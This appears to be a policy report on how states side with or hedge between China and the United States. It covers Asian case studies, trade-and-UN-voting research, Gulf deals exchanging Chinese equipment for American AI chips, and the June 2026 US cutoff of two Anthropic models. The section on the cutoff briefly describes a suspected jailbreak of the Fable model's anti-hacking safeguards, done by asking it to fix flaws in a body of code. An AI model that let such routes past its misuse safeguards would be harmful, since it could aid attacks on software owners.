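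Many Western scholars expected Asia to repeat Europe's history of arms races and alliances against rising powers. David Kang argued in *Getting Asia Wrong* (2003) that this had not happened, and that Asian states seemed to be bandwagoning with China. Vietnam, for example, had fought a border war with China in 1979 but had more than halved its army since the late 1980s. Kang thought scholars relied too much on European history, and that China's neighbours had long been used to living beside a much larger state. He later called their policy "accommodation" and placed it between balancing and bandwagoning.

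In *Will Asia's Past Be Its Future?*, Amitav Acharya agreed that the pessimists had been wrong about Asia but questioned the evidence for bandwagoning. Asian governments traded with China because it made their countries richer, and Acharya did not count this as deference. Several of them were strengthening their military ties with the United States at the same time. None of these states had taken China's side in a serious dispute, so this is a good objection to the word "bandwagoning". It is a weaker objection to Kang's observation that few of them were balancing.

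Kang's main evidence for that observation is military spending, which *American Grand Strategy and East Asian Security in the Twenty-First Century* puts at roughly half its 1990 level in East Asia as a share of national income. A country whose economy has tripled while that share has halved spends 50% more on its forces than before, so the figure is better evidence that governments were not alarmed than that they were defenceless.

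Robert Ross (2008), in *Balance of Power Politics and the Rise of China*, found that South Korea and Taiwan accommodated China. Both faced overwhelming Chinese military strength and depended heavily on China's economy. Japan and most of Southeast Asia also depended on trade with China, but the sea and the American navy protected them, and they strengthened their ties with Washington. Trade alone therefore cannot explain the difference. Ross's cases cannot show whether military exposure would have been enough without trade, because South Korea and Taiwan also depended on China's economy.

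Later events don't fit Ross's account well. In 2016, 2020 and 2024, Taiwan's voters elected presidents from the party most opposed to Beijing. In 2017 South Korea let the United States install a missile defence battery over China's objections, and China responded with a boycott of South Korean shops and package tours. South Korea kept the battery, but that October it told China it had no plans to add more. Chinese military power seems to make governments careful but not to determine which side they take.

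Cheng-Chwee Kuik offered another way to describe such mixed behaviour in *The Essence of Hedging* (2008), which compares Malaysia and Singapore. Kuik defined hedging as pursuing several policies meant to offset one another when the stakes are high and the future is uncertain. Both countries seek gains from China through trade and regular diplomacy, and Malaysia also defers to China on selected issues. They insure themselves by buying weapons, keeping up military ties with the United States, and drawing other powers into the region so that none dominates it. Kuik attributed Singapore's lack of deference to domestic politics. Most Singaporeans are ethnic Chinese, and the government did not want its neighbours to see the country as a Chinese outpost. It waited until 1990 to open diplomatic relations with China, after Indonesia had restored its own.

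According to Kuik, states can hedge only as long as they face no immediate threat and the great powers are not in an all-out contest. In The National Interest's *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, John Mearsheimer predicts that such a contest will come if China keeps growing rapidly. He expects that almost every Asian state will then have to choose a side, because China and the United States will both press it to and most are too weak to do without a protector. Kang disagrees. According to Brands's (2018) summary in *Roundtable 10-19*, Kang later argued that China's rise does not particularly threaten most East Asian states, and that intense competition will follow only if the United States makes unwise choices.

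### Cambodia, the Philippines, Australia and Singapore

Cambodia has come closest to joining China. In July 2012, as chair of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), it refused to let a joint statement mention disputes in the South China Sea, and the foreign ministers' annual meeting ended without one for the first time in 45 years. In 2017 it called off a yearly military exercise with the United States. It also let China pay for the expansion of its naval base at Ream, where two Chinese warships spent much of 2024. Export dependence cannot explain this, because Cambodia sold several times as much to the United States as to China. Larson's argument about insecure rulers fits better. Cambodia's supreme court dissolved the main opposition party in 2017, the European Union withdrew some trade preferences in response, and China kept lending without political conditions. Even so, when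 fighting broke out with Thailand in July 2025, Cambodia welcomed President Trump's mediation and nominated him for the Nobel Peace Prize.

The Philippines turned towards China and then away from it within seven years. Rodrigo Duterte became president in June 2016, days before an international tribunal rejected China's claim to most of the South China Sea. He set the ruling aside. He resented American criticism of the killings in his war on drugs, and on a visit to Beijing that October he announced his "separation" from the United States. He came home with $24 billion in Chinese pledges, but little of the money arrived, and Chinese vessels kept harassing Filipino ones. In 2021 Duterte restored a military agreement with the United States that he had given notice to end. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., opened four more bases to American forces in 2023, three of them in the north, towards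 Taiwan. Like Iran in 1946, the Philippines tried accommodating the stronger state and gave up when it did not moderate its demands.

Australia resisted China even though about 40% of its goods exports went there. In April 2020 it called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. Over the next year China put duties of about 80% on Australian barley and up to 218% on wine, and blocked most imports of Australian coal, lobster and timber. Australia did not back down, and in September 2021 it announced a plan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. Its farmers sold barley to Saudi Arabia, and its mines sent more coal to India and Japan, though winemakers found no market to replace China. China kept buying Australian iron ore because no other country could supply enough, and high ore prices raised the total value of Australia's exports to China in 2021.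 By the end of 2024 China had lifted nearly all the restrictions. Australia was far less vulnerable than its trade share suggested because, as in Hirschman's account, it could find other buyers for most of the goods that China refused.

Singapore is a clear case of hedging. It lets American ships and aircraft use its bases under a 1990 agreement, which it renewed in September 2019. A month later it signed an expanded defence agreement with China, its largest trading partner. In 2016 customs officers in Hong Kong seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from an exercise in Taiwan. Singapore got them back within about two months and continued training in Taiwan. Its ministers have also criticised Washington. Kang (2012), in *Is America Listening to Its East Asian Allies?*, quotes a speech in which the foreign minister, K. Shanmugam, warned Americans against anti-China rhetoric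 and called Asia "big enough to accommodate a rising China and a reinvigorated US".

What each government feared is a better guide to how these four countries responded to China than how much they traded with it. Australia sold the largest share of its exports to China but resisted it most openly, while Cambodia sold China little and sided with it. The Philippines and Australia both came to see China as a threat and could rely on an alliance with the United States. Cambodia had no such alliance and worried more about Thailand, Vietnam and its own opposition. Duterte is the exception, since he turned towards China despite having the same ally and the same dispute with China as the presidents before and after him. This suggests that one ruler's preferences can outweigh a country's position for a few years.

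### Measuring the effect of trade

Statistical studies can cover many more countries, but researchers have to decide what counts as alignment and separate cause from correlation. A government that already likes China may sign more trade deals with it, and a country near China may trade with it and defer to it because of its location.

Flores-Macías and Kreps (2013), in *The Foreign Policy Consequences of Trade*, examined whether African and Latin American governments that traded more with China from 1992 to 2006 also voted more like it at the UN General Assembly. They used the Assembly's annual votes on resolutions about human rights in particular countries, in which China votes against condemning any country. They estimated the effect of trade on votes and of votes on trade together, to avoid mistaking one for the other.

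*Foreign policy and trade*, The Journalist's Resource's summary of the research, reports a small effect of trade overall and a larger one where the trade mattered most to the smaller partner. A 1% increase in trade went with a 0.02% convergence in voting, so even doubling trade would bring a country only about 2% closer to China. A typical increase in the importance of the trade to the partner went with 12% more convergence. Angola's trade with China, for example, equalled 25% of its national income in 2006, while Angola mattered far less to China. The researchers' 2013 article in The Diplomat, *No Strings Attached?*, calls this a "gravitational effect" and allows that China may not have planned it.

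Human rights votes may overstate China's influence, because many governments dislike such resolutions for reasons of their own. In *Power Plays and Balancing Acts*, Carmody, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2019) studied 50 African states from 1971 to 2013, using UN votes on a wide range of subjects and governments' annual UN speeches. More trade with China was associated with positions closer to those of the United States, except in human rights votes, where it was associated with voting like China. Carmody and colleagues think African governments use Chinese trade to gain room to bargain with both powers, and side with China on human rights to keep Western governments out of their internal affairs.

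A government also gives up very little by casting a UN vote. In *Assessing China's Economic and Political Power Play*, Yuelin Wang (2022) points out that a group of democracies had been moving closer to China in their UN voting since the early 1990s but still publicly opposed its policy in Hong Kong. Their voting therefore didn't mean they were aligned with China.

Kastner (2016), in *Buying Influence?*, counted concessions that China had asked for. One was economic: recognition as a market economy, which makes it harder to impose anti-dumping duties on Chinese goods. The others were political statements of support over Taiwan and Tibet. Countries that depended more on trade with China were more likely to recognise it as a market economy, but the link between trade and political support was much less clear. Australia fits this pattern. It recognised China as a market economy in 2005 in order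 to start talks on a trade agreement, but 15 years later it accepted heavy losses in some industries rather than give way on a political matter.

Later work on harder political questions also finds limited effects. Wang, Pearson and Kastner (2023), in *Do China's Foreign Economic Ties Lead to Influence Abroad?*, examined how governments reacted to China's actions in Hong Kong and Xinjiang. Governments with closer economic ties to China were less likely to criticise it, but the effect varied a lot with the kind of tie, and a country's level of democracy and development mattered more. Yuelin Wang found that aid was associated with support for China on these two issues, while trade was associated with the easier step of attending summits of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. China has also set up an organisation for cooperation on AI, and willingness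 to attend its meetings may be just as weak a sign of alignment.

Kleinman and colleagues made the most careful attempt to establish cause. They measured dependence by estimating the percentage change in a country's real income when a partner's productivity rises by 1%, rather than by the volume of trade. If the number is 0.01, a 10% rise in Chinese productivity raises the country's real income by 0.1%. A partner's growth helps a country by enlarging the market for its exports and making its imports cheaper, but hurts it by creating a stronger competitor. About 30% of country pairs have a negative number, often because both export raw materials, as Chile and South Africa do. In their model, governments can do political favours that help a partner grow, and these favours are worth more to a government whose country gains more from that growth.

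One study compared how 119 countries voted at the UN in 1980 and in 2010. If a country's dependence on China rose by one standard deviation more than another's, its voting moved 0.26 standard deviations further towards China. That is roughly a move from the 50th to the 60th percentile. Differences in dependence accounted for only about 5% of the differences in how far countries' votes moved.

To rule out that political friendship had caused the trade, they used the trade patterns of 1980 to calculate how much each country would have gained if China's productivity had doubled and nothing else had changed. Political favours done after 1980 cannot have affected this prediction. When they used only the part of the rise in dependence that this prediction explained, the estimated effect more than doubled. The method is still weaker than an experiment, because the countries that stood to gain most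 from China in 1980 were mainly in Southeast Asia, Oceania and parts of Africa, and anything else that drew those regions to China over the next 30 years would look like an effect of trade.

Their second test, which does not depend on China, uses the fall in the cost of air freight, which dropped by a factor of ten between 1955 and 2004. Cheaper air freight most helped pairs of countries with a long sea route but a much shorter flight between them, such as Japan and Germany. Friendly relations might have led governments to sign more trade deals, but they could not have changed these distances. Kleinman and colleagues followed each pair from 1970 to 2012 and controlled for anything that affected a country's relations with all its partners in a given year. A rise of one standard deviation in dependence brought the pair's voting 0.094 standard deviations closer. It also made the two countries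 less likely to regard each other as rivals and more likely to sign an alliance.

The two tests are good evidence that dependence causes some political movement. But the result on alliances comes from all countries combined, because China's own alliances and rivalries changed too rarely to test separately. In 2010 China had four formal allies (Iran, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia), while the United States had 49. Three decades of very fast growth had moved many countries' votes towards China but brought it hardly any allies.

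### Which side Southeast Asians would choose

The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, a think tank in Singapore, surveys officials, academics, business people and journalists across Southeast Asia every year. One question is whether ASEAN should side with China or the United States if it had to choose.

| Survey | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 39% | 61% |
| 2024 | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 2025 | 47.7% | 52.3% |
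| 2026 | 52% | 48% |

The 2023 figures reflect the 22-point American lead in International Intrigue's *The State of Southeast Asia*, and those for 2024 come from Malay Mail (2026). The 2026 survey had 2,008 respondents in 11 countries, according to The Star's *Asean survey finds China overtaking US as strategic partner* (2026). Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about two points, and ISEAS does not pick its respondents at random, so the last three results are best read as an even split. The large change came between 2023 and 2024. Respondents in Muslim-majority Malaysia and Indonesia moved about 20 points towards China after the war in Gaza began, and trade had not changed nearly enough in a year to explain that.

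The regional average covers wide differences between countries. In 2026 China was ahead in Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore, while the United States was ahead in the Philippines, Vietnam and Myanmar. Vietnam buys more from China than from any other country, but the two have rival claims in the South China Sea. Thai Examiner reports that China led by 55% to 45% in Thailand, which has no such dispute.

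American conduct seems to explain much of the latest shift. Joanne Lin's *When US leadership loses its sheen* describes an older arrangement in which China dominated the region's economy and the United States counterbalanced it in security. In 2026, for the first time, more than half of respondents to the ISEAS survey named American leadership as their biggest geopolitical concern, ahead of China's behaviour in the South China Sea, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Pushing Southeast Asia Toward China* (2026). ISEAS finished collecting answers on 20 February, before the American attack on Iran.

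But respondents still did not trust China. Fulcrum's *A Harder Balance to Keep in Southeast Asia*, a commentary from ISEAS itself, notes that more of them worried about China's growing economic and political influence than welcomed it. Asked what could worsen their view of China, 30.3% chose its interference in their countries' domestic affairs and 28% chose its strong-arm tactics in the South China Sea and on the Mekong. When they did not have to pick a side, 55.2% wanted ASEAN to become more resilient and united to resist pressure from both powers.

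## The Gulf states' exchange of Chinese equipment for American AI chips

Australia could find other customers for most of its goods when China stopped buying them, but a country that relies on foreign AI has fewer alternatives, because nearly all the suppliers of the most advanced AI are American. For a while the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia could choose between American and Chinese equipment, and both countries bought some of each. The UAE's leading AI company then promised to remove its Chinese equipment in the hope of getting American chips. This is probably the clearest case so far of a state taking sides over AI.

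### What a country depends on when it uses foreign AI

Advanced AI needs chips, data centres to house them, and models to run on them. People in the industry call these layers the AI stack. Most countries rent the data centre layer through cloud computing, where a provider sells computing power over the internet.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips made up about 60% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google and Amazon designed much of the rest, mostly for their own data centres. The US government can withhold chips by refusing an export licence, approving fewer than the buyer wants, or leaving the application unanswered. Chips that the buyer has already installed keep working, but they lose value because Nvidia brings out a better generation about once a year.

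Amazon had about 29% of the world cloud market in late 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, according to Synergy Research Group. A provider can cut off a customer by closing its account. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them soon after Nayara went to court. A customer that loses its cloud provider keeps any data it has copied elsewhere but loses the computing power. Chatham House, a British think tank, also finds that American allies are increasingly worried about the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets US authorities demand data from American companies even when they store it abroad.

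Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received almost 90% of business spending on language models in 2025, according to Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. These developers keep their best models on servers they control and sell access, which they can revoke within hours. A customer that loses access keeps only the answers it has already received. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, reports that when the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026, people abroad worried mainly about an American "kill switch".

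Open-weight models are different because their developers publish the trained parameters. Anyone can download a copy and keep using it without permission. The best ones are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models.

A country is therefore hardest to cut off from AI if it owns its chips and runs an open-weight model on them. Who owns the chips matters more than where they are, because an American company must obey American law even when its data centre is in Abu Dhabi.

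### G42 gives up its Chinese suppliers

G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, so its choice of suppliers is close to being government policy. After its founding in 2018, it worked closely with Chinese companies. It used Huawei equipment, set up a Covid-19 testing laboratory with the genetics company BGI, and ran a vaccine trial with Sinopharm. Its investment fund also bought a stake in ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

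In 2023 the United States began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to much of the Middle East, because it feared China would obtain the chips or use them remotely. That December Peng Xiao, chief executive of the Abu Dhabi firm G42, told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both sides and would phase out Chinese hardware. Early in 2024 G42 said it had disposed of its Chinese investments. Lunate, an Abu Dhabi firm that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, reportedly took over the fund that had held them, so some of the stakes may only have moved from one Abu Dhabi firm to another.

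Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud and to remove Chinese equipment. Both companies accepted security commitments that the two governments had helped negotiate.

G42 made these promises before it was assured of large chip deliveries. That November, American officials were still choosing among options that ranged from permissive to restrictive, according to The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* (2024). The UAE had given up much of its bargaining power early, and then had to wait another year for G42's first large licence.

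### The campus and its conditions

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments unveiled a plan for the largest AI campus outside the United States. It was to cover 10 square miles and use 5 gigawatts of power from nuclear, solar and gas plants. G42 would build the campus and operate it with American companies. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 km of the UAE, close enough for American cloud companies to serve from the campus without long delays. The UAE could thus help make other countries dependent on American AI too.

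The plan reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and approved providers, and the UAE promised stricter checks on who used it. An early draft reportedly let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies.

The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for access to the chips, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). These data centres belong to Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The UAE could offer a lot of money. Chatham House puts its planned investment in AI infrastructure at $200 billion. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that funds in the region were discussing a share in an OpenAI financing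 round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

Its other main contributions were land and electricity, which AI companies have struggled to find quickly enough in the United States. The electricity supply is limited, however, and at full capacity the campus could use power equal to up to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

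The largest change in the terms came in July 2026, when the Commerce Department moved the UAE into a group of countries that includes many close American allies. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who can now receive advanced chips there without a licence:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies
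- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI
- G42 and its cloud business, Core42, until 6 April 2027

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence or a place on the list. G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline or reapply to stay on the list. Days after the rule took effect, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. Combs's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, welcomed the new status and argued that it would strengthen AI security.

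The deadline gives Washington the kind of leverage Prussia had when its customs treaties came up for renewal, but Washington gets it after less than nine months, whereas Prussia had to wait many years.

Washington's stated reasons for the upgrade had more to do with Iran than with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's defence partnership with the United States and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. It also cites the UAE's reaffirmed promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in the United States. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also points to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. The UAE got its best terms after helping in the war, more than two years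 after G42 promised to drop its Chinese equipment.

### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Humain, owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, has made similar plans while keeping more of Saudi Arabia's options open. In November 2025 it announced that it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Hours later the Commerce Department authorised Humain to buy up to 35,000, about 6% of that number, and G42 to buy the same amount, on condition that both met security and reporting requirements.

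Humain's plans remain much larger than its projects. Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports plans for more than 6 GW of computing capacity and an initial attempt to raise $2.5 billion. The expansion that Humain and Nvidia announced in October 2026 was for up to 84 megawatts (MW), little more than 1% of the planned capacity. An unnamed American customer will get 50 of the 84 MW, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

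Huawei still provides cloud services to the Saudi government, as Chatham House notes, and Chinese companies have partnerships across the country's telecoms industry. Aramco, the state oil company, was running a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in its own data centre by early 2025. Saudi Arabia has not received the UAE's upgrade. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a November 2026 rule restored earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, including Saudi Arabia's.

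### What had arrived by December 2026

Announcements of Gulf chip deals often mix plans, permissions and deliveries. Much less is known to be running than governments have approved.

| Date | Recipient | Chips | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| By September 2025 | Microsoft in the UAE | Equal to 21,500 older Nvidia A100s | Delivered |
| September 2025 | Microsoft in the UAE | Equal to another 60,400 A100s | Licensed |
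| November 2025 | G42 and Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s each | Licensed |
| August 2026 | Aleria, an Abu Dhabi company | 16,000 | Deployed |
| October 2026 | Humain | About 27,000 | First phase due by the end of 2026 |
| November 2026 | Qatar | 300,000 | Approved |

The Aleria figure comes from CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026), and the Qatari figure from Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). American companies will own most of the capacity in Qatar, as in the UAE, because up to 200,000 of Qatar's chips will go to American data centres there. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) values the exports at tens of billions of dollars.

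Humain's October plan implies about 3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, G42's 35,000 chips would need roughly 110 MW, or about 2% of the planned Abu Dhabi campus. Construction of the campus's first phase, a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, began in 2025. The first 200 MW was due in 2026, and EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described it as expected in late October.

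The war with Iran has changed the plan for the remaining capacity. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and in March 2026 the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters reports that officials now expect to spread the remaining capacity across the country and are considering underground sites and air defences. G42 insists that work is on schedule, and Nvidia's Ruth Berry told Combs that the company remained committed to the region (*AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*, 2026). Hosting American AI has brought the UAE a military risk that buying it from abroad would have avoided.

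In Washington, the dispute is over whether to export so many chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 in a scandal involving a suspected Chinese spy, though Nvidia reappointed him within weeks. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that members of Congress used the episode to press for several chip-control bills. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to check where exported chips are, which would leave buyers a little less free to use them as they like. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that Congress has limited direct power over exports because the executive branch issues the licences.

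The executive branch tightened its own rules on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies to have a licence for their American chips. Countries that tolerate evasion can lose their favourable export status, so the UAE could lose the upgrade it received in July. On 23 November, the Commerce Department announced the Qatar deal. Washington is selling the Gulf far more chips while taking more control over who uses them.

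### Joining, hedging or buying

Chatham House judges that the UAE has "picked a side" and calls its choice alignment from a position of strength. Chatham House is right that the UAE has picked a side in AI, where it has bandwagoned for gain. The UAE agreed to stop working with China on AI and to pay for data centres in the United States, which add to the leader's own capacity. Buyers do not usually do either, though many of Washington's other terms, such as customer checks and reporting, are ordinary conditions on a sensitive purchase.

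The claim about strength is only partly right. The UAE got access that few other countries in its position have, and no one forced it to build the campus. But its main AI company may have to become American to keep that access after April 2027. The United States largely meets Walt's conditions for using supplies as leverage. It has a near-monopoly on the best chips, can change the supply at will, and needs the Gulf's money and electricity less than the Gulf needs its chips.

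Outside AI, the UAE has continued to hedge. Huawei helped build its 5G mobile networks, and talks on buying American F-35 fighters stalled in 2021 partly because the UAE would not remove that equipment. China is its largest trading partner, and the two countries' air forces trained together in Xinjiang in 2023 and 2024. In January 2024 the UAE joined the BRICS group, in which China is a leading member. Two years later it joined Pax Silica, the US-led grouping on AI supply chains. In November 2026 it was deepening its AI cooperation with the United States alongside Israel and Qatar, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact as Nvidia crisis clouds* (2026).

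The break with China was incomplete even in AI. In September 2025 an Abu Dhabi university, with G42's help, released K2 Think, a model adapted from an open-weight model by China's Alibaba. The developers later replaced Alibaba's model with a base model of their own. An export licence can keep Huawei's hardware out of a data centre much more easily than it can stop engineers from downloading a Chinese model.

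Saudi Arabia is hedging even in AI, buying Nvidia chips while its government still uses Huawei's cloud. It may move closer to Washington if it must do so to get the chip licences it needs.

The UAE relies on American forces for protection, so some of what looks like joining the leader for gain may be balancing against Iran, much as Poland balanced against a dangerous neighbour when it joined NATO. The UAE seems to have been seeking gain first, because G42 turned away from China more than two years before Iran attacked. Fear of Iran could still explain why the UAE has accepted such demanding terms since then.

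So far the UAE has rarely had to choose between the chips and something it wanted more. Its behaviour when it faces that choice would distinguish between the three explanations.

| Situation | Joined for gain | Hedging | Only buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei can supply comparable chips in large numbers | Stays while Washington's rewards are larger | Buys from both | Buys the better offer once its commitments allow |
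| Washington asks it to remove Huawei from its mobile networks | Agrees in return for a further reward | Offers a partial removal | Refuses, since its phone networks were not part of the deal |
| The United States and China clash over Taiwan | Supports Washington if the rewards continue | Avoids taking a side | Stays out and keeps to its contracts |

What G42 does by its April 2027 deadline will provide some evidence sooner. If it becomes an American company, the UAE will have given up much of its control over the firm it would need in order to switch suppliers, which a hedging state would try hard to avoid. If G42 stays Emirati and applies for approval again, Washington's answer will show how much it values the UAE's money and electricity.

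## How allies responded when Washington cut off AI models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners from using two American AI models, and the developer switched them off. Users had no advance notice, whereas the UAE knows when its chip privileges expire. The order treated British and Japanese users the same as Chinese ones. Eleven days after the cut-off, the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, the US-led grouping on AI supply chains. EU governments had approved the EU's entry before the cut-off, so it could not have prompted their approval.

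### The order and its reversal

Anthropic had offered Mythos, its most capable line of models, only to selected organisations, though access for allied countries had been widening. In the second week of June, the company released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to partners in Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

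At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department containing an export-control directive. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it, the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports. Washington normally uses such directives for goods such as chips. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

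According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users. Its older models kept working, so customers abroad lost only the newest abilities.

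The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. The method was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic complied, but argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. The government explained much less, though an official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

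Washington also limited access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It later lifted both restrictions, and by November Anthropic was selling a newer version of its public model, Fable 5.2.

Allied governments had some reason to think that the order was not aimed at them. The White House was already in a dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to remove protections on its technology, and President Trump had called it "radical left" and ordered federal agencies to stop using it (The National, 2026). Americans also lost access to the two models. In Walt's terms, the order was weak evidence of hostile intentions towards allies.

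The cutoff was much better evidence that allies' access was insecure. A disagreement about one company's safeguards had ended that access overnight, and allies were not exempt. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, but its British staff counted as foreign nationals like any others.

On Levy and Thompson's account, such interference might have provoked a coalition like the League of Armed Neutrality of 1780. But the league's members already had ships of their own to protect, while a group of states would have needed years to build a substitute for the best American models, and Washington lifted the restriction within months.

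India joined Pax Silica in February. On 25 June, during the grouping's second summit, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in India's IT ministry, said that India wanted assurances from the United States against "abrupt AI technology cutoffs". The Indian news site NewKerala carried this story alongside IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). Membership probably had not given India such an assurance, since it still needed to ask for one.

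### What signing Pax Silica commits a state to

Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes the aim as a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China on the supply chains behind AI. Those supply chains run from mines and power stations to chips, data centres and models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that the State Department had always presented Pax Silica as more about AI than chips, although many Indian commentators took it for a semiconductor club.

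ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from an American technology think tank, lists seven founding signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Netherlands and the UAE came to the first summit but did not sign. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026, and India followed.

The largest group joined the Pax Silica declaration at the second summit, in June. IANS names nine newcomers (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the European Union), while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports ten that week. By August the declaration had 25 signatories.

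The June summit also produced some practical projects. Pax Pass is meant to speed trusted shipments of AI equipment through Panama by checking the cargo in advance, and the United States promised it $50 million. Another project was a training programme in advanced manufacturing with Stanford University. Separately, 35 countries signed a statement on "AI opportunity", which favours growth over strict regulation. Thirteen days after the US government issued its directive against Anthropic's models, Helberg told the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

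The declaration is about a page long. Its signatories affirm, recognise, believe, encourage and intend, but they do not commit to doing anything by a given date. It contains no budget, no list of banned suppliers and no penalty for members that ignore it.

At least two versions of the Pax Silica declaration are in circulation. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* printed one at the launch. Another, the *Pax Silica Declaration* on the Lithuanian government's website, has softer wording.

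| Subject | Version printed at the launch | Version on the Lithuanian site |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on others | Reduce "coercive dependencies" | Reduce "excessive dependencies" |
| Unfair competition | "State-backed overcapacity" | "Overcapacity" |
| Sensitive technology | Protect it from "countries or entities of concern" | Protect it from undue access, with no mention of whose |
| Data networks | Build only trusted ones, outside the control of such countries | Build trusted ones |
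| President Trump | Named as the inspiration | Not named |

Neither version names China, but only the first contains the phrases that most clearly point to it. It is unclear which version each member signed. Lithuania belongs to the EU, so the softer second version was probably at least circulating among European governments.

### How the EU came to join

France was the most vocal critic of Pax Silica. *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that France portrayed the grouping as an attempt to colonise Europe and as incompatible with the EU's plans to depend less on foreign technology. France and several other governments also wanted to know who would run it, how it related to the G7, and whether it would affect the EU's own rules on exports and foreign investment. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were firmly in favour. The Next Web's *The EU signs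 up to Pax Silica* notes that France disputed reports that it alone had held up the decision.

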